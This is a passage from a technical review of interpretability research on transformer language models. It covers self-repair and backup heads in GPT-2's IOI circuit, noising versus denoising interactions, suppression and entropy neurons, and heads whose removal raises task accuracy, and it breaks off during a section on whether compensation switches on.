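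As evidence that cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total effects for the worst ones that GradDrop corrected. The direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect in one case and 12.2 times in another, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. A third case had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

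GIM, a method from Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), also modifies the backward pass to account for interactions between components. Gong and colleagues group GIM with GradDrop as methods that correct for how self-repair distorts attribution scores.

These corrections help identify primary components when self-repair hides their importance. They can't reveal a backup that has no effect in the intact model, because blocking one layer at a time doesn't remove the primary components that keep the backup inactive.

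### Interaction effects in activation patching

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient approximations, but its results still depend on what the rest of the network is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual noising measurement combines a component's own effect with an interaction term.

The derivation needs only two components. Let Y(A, B) be the output, where 1 means that a component has its clean value and 0 its corrupted value. Noising A starts from the clean run, and denoising A starts from the corrupted one:

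noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)

denoising effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)

The difference between the two is the interaction:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

so the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For the OR gate above, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, so the interaction is −1. For the AND gate it is +1, and for the ADDER gate it is 0.

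In a real transformer, B stands for everything that bypasses the patched component, which means the residual stream coming from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. The interaction therefore measures how much a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is reading the clean prompt or the corrupted one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it equals

δ_Aᵀ · H · δ_B

where δ_A and δ_B are the changes in the component and in its bypass, and H describes the average curvature of the later computation. If later layers were linear, H would be zero and so would the interaction. It also shrinks when the two prompts are similar, because δ_A and δ_B are then small.

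The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters. On a subject-verb agreement task in GPT-2 small where the prompts differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

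Similar prompts have a drawback, though. Swapping the names leaves one of them repeated, so the patch doesn't disturb the detection of repeated names, and noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26.

### Hidden and inflated heads in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, using unrelated names for the corrupted prompts. The table gives some of the clearest cases. Effects are in logit difference, and rank 1 is the most helpful head.

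| Head | Class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.58 (1) | +0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup | +0.48 (4) | +0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup | +0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
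| 10.7 | Negative | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | +0.37 |

Noising understates the importance of the name movers. Head 9.9 can raise the logit difference by 2.58 when nothing else in the model favours "Mary", but corrupting it in an otherwise clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29. Head 9.6, another of the three main name movers, even looks harmful under noising, so ranking heads by noising alone would place it near the bottom of the list, next to the negative heads.

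Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the reverse. They top the noising ranking almost entirely because of the interaction, since they contribute almost nothing to the answer on their own. Whether this inflates their importance depends on the question being asked, because the model needs these heads, but their contribution matters only if later heads use it. Ranking by denoising has the opposite fault of leaving eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads out of the top 26, while noising includes all nine.

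The denoising effects behind these averages also varied a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the variation was larger than the average effect.

A negative interaction suggests redundancy but doesn't show what a head is redundant with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in pairs and groups and calculated a cross-interaction:

effect of removing A and B = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

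A positive cross-interaction means that each component matters more once the other is removed, as a backup should. For three of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), the cross-interaction with the name movers was at most 0.02 in magnitude, so removing these heads mattered about as much with the name movers present as without them. All three still have the negative interaction expected of a redundant head.

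Other backups did respond. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2, which favours the wrong name in the intact model, went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues selected backups by their direct effect after the knockout, while these figures are total effects, which include the responses of later heads. A head's direct effect could therefore grow without its total effect growing.

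The same test also showed compensation between MLP layers in a task other than IOI. In a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, removing MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.37 and removing MLP layer 2 lowered it by 0.52. Removing both lowered it by 1.11, about 0.22 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

### What negative components do to faithfulness scores

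A circuit's faithfulness gap is the model's score minus the score of the circuit run alone. As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, this equals the effect of noising everything the circuit leaves out. From the table above, a circuit containing every head except 10.7 therefore has a gap of −1.25, which means it scores 1.25 higher than the full model.

Leaving out helpful heads as well can cancel this excess, as probably happened in Wang and colleagues' naive circuit. Once an automated search has pruned a few helpful components, pruning a negative one moves the circuit's score back towards the model's, so a search that rewards a close match will count this as an improvement.

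The effects of removing heads are also not additive. Removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit was gone, removing the other 118 heads therefore raised the logit difference by 1.08, which means they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name. When the circuit was intact, removing the same heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so a single importance score for them can't be right in both cases.

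One alternative is to compare the circuit's full probability distribution with the model's, using the KL divergence. This counts overshooting as an error, so a circuit can't score higher than the full model. But a better KL score doesn't guarantee a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four automated methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts.

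Some disagreement is unsurprising, since a tiny change in probability can flip an answer while a larger one can leave it unchanged. Geng and colleagues argue that running a circuit alone also causes disagreement, because it replaces all the signals outside the circuit. The remaining components then receive inputs they wouldn't normally receive and behave differently. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent ranking errors reversed. They didn't study negative heads specifically, but these heads are obvious candidates for this distortion, because how much they suppress an answer depends on how strongly earlier heads predict it.

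### Scoring heads by how much their effect grows

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes about 10,000 experiments, and the number of larger groups soon becomes unmanageable. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting with a known set of primary heads and asking which other heads become more important once the primaries are removed.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without its primaries. The score is the growth in the head's effect:

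growth = E(effect with primaries removed) − E(effect in the intact model)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then for each prompt

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by the same probabilities, and Gong and colleagues average the result over the prompts. In other words, E is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting most. A change that raises all logits equally counts for nothing. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the prompts need no labels.

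The two small networks from earlier show how the score separates backups from negative heads. Removing the backup had no effect on the answer's score with the primary present, but changed it by 2.5 without the primary. Removing the negative head changed the answer's score by 1 with the primary present and had no effect without it. If we square these effects and ignore the probability weights, the growth is 6.25 for the backup and −1 for the negative head, so the backup ranks far higher.

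Because the score squares the effects, it loses their direction. This could matter for heads such as 11.2, whose effect on the logit difference went from −0.36 to +0.24 by Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures. The head's role changed, but its effect became smaller in magnitude, so a score based on the logit difference alone would rank it below a head that did nothing in either condition.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

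Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable by the usual scores. Their example is a network with the output

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is the signal that produces the answer, b is the activation of the backup, and z₀ is everything else. The value of q is 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are gone.

In the intact network, q is 1, so b is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup therefore has no effect, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant component that has the same activation as the backup but no connection to the output. Any score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing only that component must therefore be the same for both. Once the primaries are removed, the output becomes z₀ + b · w, so the backup supplies the entire signal, while the irrelevant component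 still has no effect.

The proof covers only those three kinds of information, and other evidence in the intact model can reveal a backup. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups give the correct name an average of 0.19 of their attention at the last word, compared with 0.03 for other heads. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of some backups in the weights. But a researcher has to know what the backup does to look for such signs. A more general method is to check whether a head's output is large on the same prompts as the name movers' output. This identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation.

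### Recovering the eight IOI backups

Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best of the attribution methods that use only the intact model, the GradDrop part of AtP\*, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the primaries was better than that but well short of the comparison between the two states:

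| Measure of importance | Intact model | Primaries removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Actual ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The values in the last column are high for all three measures, so most of the improvement comes from subtracting the intact effect, not from the choice of measure. Many heads matter both before and after the primaries are removed, and the subtraction filters them out. Only the gradient versions require the correct answer. For GPT-2 small, the ablation version needs 283 evaluations on top of the intact run, which took about six seconds on one GPU.

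The AUC of 0.941 is less decisive than it sounds because only eight of the 141 heads are backups. Four of them ranked in the top eight, and six in the top 20. GradDrop's top eight contained none. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. But division is unstable when a head's intact effect is close to zero, so Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default. Some of the misses may also be due to the labels, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight hardly become more important.

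This evaluation could be circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that became important, which is close to what conditional co-ablation does. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads. They selected heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list were documented backups, and the other two were 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation recovered the list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating single heads in the intact model.

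These heads become more important specifically in response to losing the name movers, rather than to any serious damage to the model. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads and keeping the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal damaged IOI performance, and in how far it moved the output distribution. Using these sets as primaries gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The response also doesn't depend on changes in normalisation, since freezing normalisation raised the AUC for the name movers to 0.983.

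### Freezing, completing and removing

A head can become more important without being responsible for the repair. In a further experiment, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their intact outputs, so they could not respond to the loss. If these heads do some of the repair, freezing them should lower the logit difference further.

It fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. Freezing heads chosen for having the largest effects after the removal, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, made almost no difference (0.03).

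However, a larger loss doesn't mean a better set of backups. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by 1.36, even though none of them is a documented backup. The test also doesn't distinguish backups from negative heads. A negative head frozen at its intact output would keep suppressing the answer after the name movers were removed, which would also lower the logit difference.

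The next test was whether the recovered heads make a circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how much the model and the circuit each lost when they removed the name movers from both:

incompleteness = |loss in the full model − loss in the circuit|

The circuit without backups had a gap of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced this to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.50 for random additions. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup, so a small gap doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. The test also covers only one set of removed heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every possible set.

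In a stricter comparison, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with each method's top eight heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. With conditional co-ablation, the logit difference was off by an average of 0.99 per prompt, which Gong and colleagues call a close match, though random sets were off by only 1.24. The match was more convincing for the full output distribution, where the KL divergence was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random sets.

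### Beyond the known backups

GPT-2 small's IOI circuit is the only one with documented backups, so tests on other circuits need a different standard. Gong and colleagues measured how much repair each head performs by removing a primary set of heads and then freezing other heads one at a time. They did this for name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads, using three kinds of prompt for each. They then compared the results with the rankings from conditional co-ablation.

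The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases, but its average was only +0.123 (95% confidence interval +0.047 to +0.201). It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and only 0.03 for duplicate token heads. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how much repair most heads perform, even if the heads at the top are worth investigating.

Results from eight other models are also mixed. The researchers used each model's four strongest induction heads as primaries, removed them together with ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured the damage to performance on repeated sequences. Heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But heads chosen by the GradDrop ranking, which uses only the intact model, averaged 6.9 times as much damage as random ones. This average doesn't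 show the clear advantage that comparing the two states had on IOI.

The method also requires the analyst to supply the primary set. It still works when that set is incomplete, with an AUC of 0.94 for one name mover alone and 0.97 for two. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

Ordinary noising is a poor way to choose the set of heads because it understates the importance of those with the best backups. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, noising ranked the three name movers 10th, 12th and 142nd, while denoising ranked them first, second and third. Denoising is therefore the better starting point for this task.

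## Components that oppose the answer in other tasks and models (2024 to 2026)

Since 2024, researchers have found components that oppose the correct answer in tasks other than IOI and in models other than GPT-2 small. In several cases, removing these components made the model more accurate. Whether such a component is a defect depends on the definition of "negative".

### Three meanings of "negative"

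A component can be negative in three ways, each with its own test:

- It writes against the answer, so its direct effect on the correct token's score is negative.
- It lowers the task score once later components have responded, so ablating it raises the score.
- It raises the loss on general text, so ablating it lowers the average loss over a large sample of ordinary writing.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small writes against the answer on IOI and lowers the task score, but it slightly improves predictions on ordinary text. Name mover 9.6 writes in favour of the answer, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found using noising that it also lowers the task score.

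Training minimises loss on general text, so a component that raises this loss overall should be rare. A component that hurts one narrow task is less surprising, because little of the training text may resemble that task.

A component can also suppress a token without opposing the answer. The heads that Dahiya and Blondin traced through training help the model by suppressing the wrong name. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) describes helpful suppression in questions with several correct answers. The models raised the scores of all three answers at every step, then lowered the scores of those they had already given.

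### Neurons that suppress groups of words

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur in models trained from different random starting points. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see how the neuron changes each token's logit.

A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small group of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One such neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and another suppresses whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Prediction neurons also target a small group of related tokens, but they raise the logits.

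In all five GPT-2 medium models studied, prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point, then gave way abruptly to suppression neurons in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

Suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years will therefore oppose the right answer on any task where the answer is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Many prediction and suppression neurons deal with the same group, and the researchers think combining them gives a better estimate than any one neuron, though the evidence for this is indirect.

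Later work confirms that suppression is common. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label groups of neurons that were necessary and sufficient for particular predictions, and classed 19.5% of the groups as token suppression. Neurons that promote or suppress individual tokens were concentrated in the last layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of them, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once.

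Late suppression can also affect answers that the model seems to have worked out. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), the researchers could read the number of characters from Qwen2.5-3B's internal activations, but its last layers favoured wrong counts. By their measure, the final attention heads suppressed about 9% of the probability, the final MLP layer 8%, and the MLP layer before it 4%. These figures come from the logit lens, so they don't show how the model would perform without those components.

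GPT-2's final layer similarly lowers the score of the correct capital city when the model completes facts about countries. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) interprets this as protection against overconfidence, though it calls its explanation of the MLP layer's role "anecdotal".

### Neurons that lower confidence

Entropy neurons increase the entropy of a model's predictions, meaning they spread the probability over more tokens, without favouring or opposing any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found one, neuron 23.945, in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its weights were unusually large, which training penalises, so it was probably doing something useful. Yet it changed all the logits by nearly the same amount, which has almost no effect on the probabilities. When the researchers raised its activation, the final normalisation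 factor rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, while the correct token's rank hardly changed.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix turns a 768-dimensional vector into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the vector's space have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and the logits move closer together.

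Suppose that the stream has a length of 10 and three tokens score 40, 20 and 0 before normalisation. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to the rest. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, and the predictions change as follows:

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 0 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 |
| Probabilities | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 80.5%, 16.2%, 3.3% |
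| Loss if the first token is correct | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Loss if the third token is correct | 4.14 | 3.42 |

The neuron costs less than 0.1 when the model is right and saves about 0.7 when it is badly wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, once letting the normalisation factor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. An ablation that holds normalisation fixed, as Rushing and Nanda advise, therefore misses much of what an entropy neuron does.

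On real text, neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly, but it prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

The neuron is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. Limiting the neuron's activation during the repetition to its average from the first pass lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Induction heads partly control this response. When the researchers forced head 5.1 to attend only to the first token, as inactive heads often do, the neuron's activation fell substantially. Forcing heads 5.5 and 6.9 to do the same as well brought the activation close to its level before the repetition.

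On a task where copying is always right, this neuron would lower the score, but direct logit attribution would miss it because the neuron writes almost nothing against the answer.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by writing directly to the logits. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which moves predictions towards each token's overall frequency in the training text. This suggests that the rest of the model tends to overpredict common tokens.

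Removing normalisation is another way to test how entropy neurons work. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 medium that researchers fine-tuned to run without the rescaling step. Its three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect, as expected if they work through rescaling. Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced their effect but did not eliminate it.

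Entropy neurons can't account for the change in confidence produced by post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that models have largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training.

### Writers and cancellers

Attention heads that help represent the same task can oppose each other. A function vector is a combination of head outputs that represents a task the model has inferred from examples. For instance, inserting an antonym function vector can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) divides candidate function-vector heads into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it.

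Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a rule, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. For example, if a pair is A when its numbers add up to more than 7, then "3,5" is A and "1,2" is B. There were two families of rules, each treated as one task. In the first, the label depended on how the numbers compared with a threshold or with each other. In the second, it depended on whether their sum was divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. With three Pythia models, this gave six combinations of model and task.

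Wang first looked for heads whose direct contribution to the correct label depended on the labels in the examples, and added the heads with the largest contributions overall. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final query but different rules. For each head, the experiment measured how far its direct contribution moved the answer from the altered prompt's result back towards the original's:

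head's effect = (R_head − R_altered) / (R_original − R_altered)

R is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, and R_head is the same difference after intervening on one head. Heads that passed a significance test counted as writers if their average effect was at least +5%, and as cancellers if it was −5% or lower. Across the six combinations, this gave 54 writer assignments and 27 canceller assignments, with some heads counted on both tasks.

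These labels describe what the heads write directly. To measure the heads' effect on the task once the rest of the network responds, Wang ablated each group on 500 new prompts. Zeroing the cancellers raised R by 0.13 to 0.29 in all six cases, and zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. In Pythia-410M on the threshold rules, zeroing the writers changed R by −0.25 and zeroing the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Zeroing all 14 heads together barely changed R, which could make it seem that none of them mattered.

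Removing both groups together changed R by an amount within 0.09 of the sum of their separate effects. This suggests that most of the cancellers' opposition doesn't depend on the writers. If it did, removing the writers would also have removed much of the opposition, as removing the name movers does for head 10.7.

Zeroing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but the models started at only 55% to 61% on a choice between two labels. Replacing the writers with their average outputs raised accuracy on the divisibility rules by 4 to 9 points, even though it lowered R on average. The choice of rules may partly explain this. If the number pairs are drawn evenly, about 29% of the sums are divisible by the chosen number, so a model could score about 71% by always choosing the label for "not divisible". Accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than R for the two roles.

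Ranking heads by the size of their ablation effect doesn't separate writers from cancellers either. Wang found that on the threshold rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, the top 20 included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

### One head with opposite roles

The strongest canceller in Pythia-410M, head 11.4 (L11.H4 in the paper's notation), had an effect of −22% on the threshold rules and −19% on the divisibility rules. Almost all of its direct opposition came from the positions of the labels in the examples.

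This opposition could come from where the head attends or from what it reads there. Han-yu Wang separated the two by keeping every attention weight fixed and shuffling the value vectors between positions. The shuffle removed 82% of the head's negative contribution on the threshold rules and 52% on the divisibility rules. For the strongest canceller in each of the six combinations, it removed 52% to 83%.

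The opposition therefore depends on which content receives which weight. The shuffle would not have affected a head that wrote the same vector against the answer from every position. The test doesn't show why combining these examples produces the wrong label, or what later components do with the result.

Head 11.4 helps on antonyms. Zeroing it lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.028 to 0.109), but had almost no effect on prompts asking for capital cities. The six cancellers from the threshold rules showed a much larger reversal as a group. Zeroing all six lowered the correct antonym's logit by 1.56, though they still opposed the answer on capital cities.

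Wang compared the two labels on the number tasks but measured only the correct answer's logit on the word tasks, which weakens the comparison between the two kinds of task. A change that lowered every token's logit equally would count as harm on antonyms, although it wouldn't affect the model's choice. The reversal would be more convincing if the correct antonym's logit had also fallen relative to those of other words.

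### Removing heads to improve accuracy

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for heads whose removal improves performance on a task, and they made no assumptions about what the heads do. They tested three language models with about 3 billion parameters each on arithmetic, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and writing short programs (MBPP).

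The researchers first zeroed each head individually on a set of discovery questions and kept the ten whose removal gave the best results. They then tried all 175 combinations of up to three of these heads and chose the best. Finally, they tested that combination on separate questions that they had not used to choose it.

On arithmetic, removing the chosen heads raised SmolLM3's accuracy from 70.40% to 83.50%. All twelve combinations of model and task improved, mostly by much less:

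| Gain in percentage points | Arithmetic | BoolQ | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 13.10 | 2.35 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.40 | 2.14 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.30 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 5.20 |

Testing on new questions matters because the best of 175 combinations will often look good by luck on the questions used to choose it. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms, such as SmolLM3's improvement on MBPP, which is eight more programs out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues also say they haven't established whether different discovery questions would lead to the same heads or similar gains.

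These heads lower the task score, but the experiment doesn't show whether they write against the answer directly or disrupt it through later components. SmolLM3 also ran without its extended reasoning mode, so the large arithmetic gain may not carry over to that mode.

### Small removals and sudden collapse in code completion

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, removed far more heads from StarCoder2, a family of code models, while the models completed Java programs. They trained an image model to summarise each head's attention pattern and grouped similar patterns. A classifier then used these groups to predict whether a completion would be correct.

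Katzy and colleagues ranked the heads by SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a classifier's prediction. Some heads were associated with correct completions, some with incorrect ones, and some with neither. They zeroed increasing numbers of heads from each group, up to 800 where the model had enough, and compared the results with those of zeroing random heads.

Removing a few heads from either end of the ranking tended to help. The largest gain was in predicting the end of a line, where the 15-billion-parameter model made a net 271 more correct predictions out of 2,000. Removing heads associated with correct completions could also improve results, so the ranking shows only which attention patterns help to predict success, not which heads oppose the answer.

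The 271 predictions correspond to the paper's main reported gain of 13.6%, but the model had originally got half of the 2,000 cases wrong. For example, the removal could have corrected 400 of the 1,000 wrong predictions and made 129 of the 1,000 right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that was right 80% of the time in ordinary use would gain 8 percentage points and lose about 10, so the removal would make it less accurate.

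Removing more heads caused a collapse in which every correct prediction became wrong and no wrong prediction became right. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, removing 200 heads associated with correct completions or 100 associated with incorrect ones caused this collapse on string completion. On line endings, the collapse required removing twice as many heads of either kind. Removing random or neutral heads caused a more gradual decline.

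Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads might settle the competition, while removing many might eventually disable the last working circuit. They haven't tested this, and the collapse could also come from damage to functions that every circuit needs.

### How training could produce a head that hurts one task

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which a head harms one task because another task needs it. They prove that this can happen in a small attention model with three heads, trained on two tasks:

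task A: inputs U and V, correct output bV

task B: inputs U and W, correct output aU + cW

U, V and W are each randomly +1 or −1, and a, b and c are positive constants. The model has to use the same weight, w, for U on both tasks. The correct weight is 0 on task A, where U is irrelevant, and a on task B. If the model has learned V and W correctly, its average squared error is w² on task A and (w − a)² on task B. The best compromise is w = a/2.

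With a = 2, the model converges to w = 1 and has an error of 1 on each task. Setting w to 0 would remove the error on task A but raise the error on task B to 4. The average error would double, from 1 to 2.

A single ablation can do this only if one head carries U without carrying V or W. The training objective doesn't require that, since it depends only on the total weight for each input. But Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small random starting weights concentrates each input in one head. Each input is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, so the chance that neither V nor W shares a head with U is (2/3)² = 4/9. In those cases, removing the head that carries U improves task A and harms task B, even though training has found the best solution for the two together.

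The theory shows that a head that lowers the score on one task isn't necessarily a training failure. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the theory offers one possible mechanism and doesn't identify what caused the gains in the language models they tested. The small model also has to compromise because it can't adjust the weight for U to suit the task. A language model can usually distinguish an arithmetic question from a reading question, so it may be able to avoid this conflict.

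## Whether compensation switches on or was present all along (2026)

An ablation compares a network with and without a component. It does not show what happens between those two states, so two accounts of self-repair fit the results equally well. In one, a backup component starts contributing to the answer only when the primary component fails. In the other, a later component always opposes the primary component's signal, and the opposition disappears when the signal does.

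Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant heads that an ablation activates. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued instead that self-repair in general occurs because later components already oppose a signal and oppose it less when it is weakened or removed. They tested this by weakening a signal in steps. If a later component switches on, its contribution should stay level until the signal is weak enough and then jump, whereas if it has a fixed tendency to oppose the signal, its contribution should change in proportion to the signal.

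### A scale for signal strength

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it claimed. For example, "The Louvre is in Paris" could be paired with "The Louvre is in Rome". The score was the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong verdict.

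In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried much of the verdict. Giving these neurons the values they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the score. Ahmad and colleagues call them the core, and their scale measures how strongly the core signals the right verdict. If a core neuron has the activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, then

m = (a + a′)/2

Δ = a′ − a

activation at strength λ = m − (λ/2) · Δ

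Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, λ = +1 gives 5, the normal value. λ = 0 gives 3, halfway between the two, which points to neither verdict. λ = −1 gives 1, the normal value for the false statement. Strengths below −1 exaggerate the reversal; for example, λ = −3 gives −3.

### The nested intervention and the linear law

To measure what a later neuron contributes at a given strength, the researchers placed one intervention inside another. They fixed the core at strength λ on the statement, and ran the partner statement with its core at the same strength. They then gave the later neuron the activation it had in the partner run and recorded how far the score fell:

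E(λ) = score with the core at λ − score after also swapping the later neuron

A positive E means the neuron supports the right verdict at that strength, and a negative E means it opposes that verdict. Both scores come from a model with the same altered core, so the damage from altering the core cancels out. At λ = 0 the core has the same value on both statements, so any remaining contribution must come from information that reached the later neuron by another route.

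The proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the contribution at λ = 0, and γ is how much of the contribution depends on the core's signal. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal is withdrawn. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on towards the answer.

### A component that looks dormant

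A component with own = +1 and γ = −1 contributes E = 1 − λ, which is 0 in the intact model and +1 at λ = 0. Other routes supply +1 of support throughout, but in the intact model the core's signal subtracts 1. An experimenter who measured only those two points would call the component a backup switched on by the damage, although its two coefficients never changed.

The table compares this component with a negative one (own = 0, γ = −1) and with a real switch that turns on once the signal reaches zero.

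| Signal strength λ | own = +1, γ = −1 | own = 0, γ = −1 | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| +0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (neutral) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

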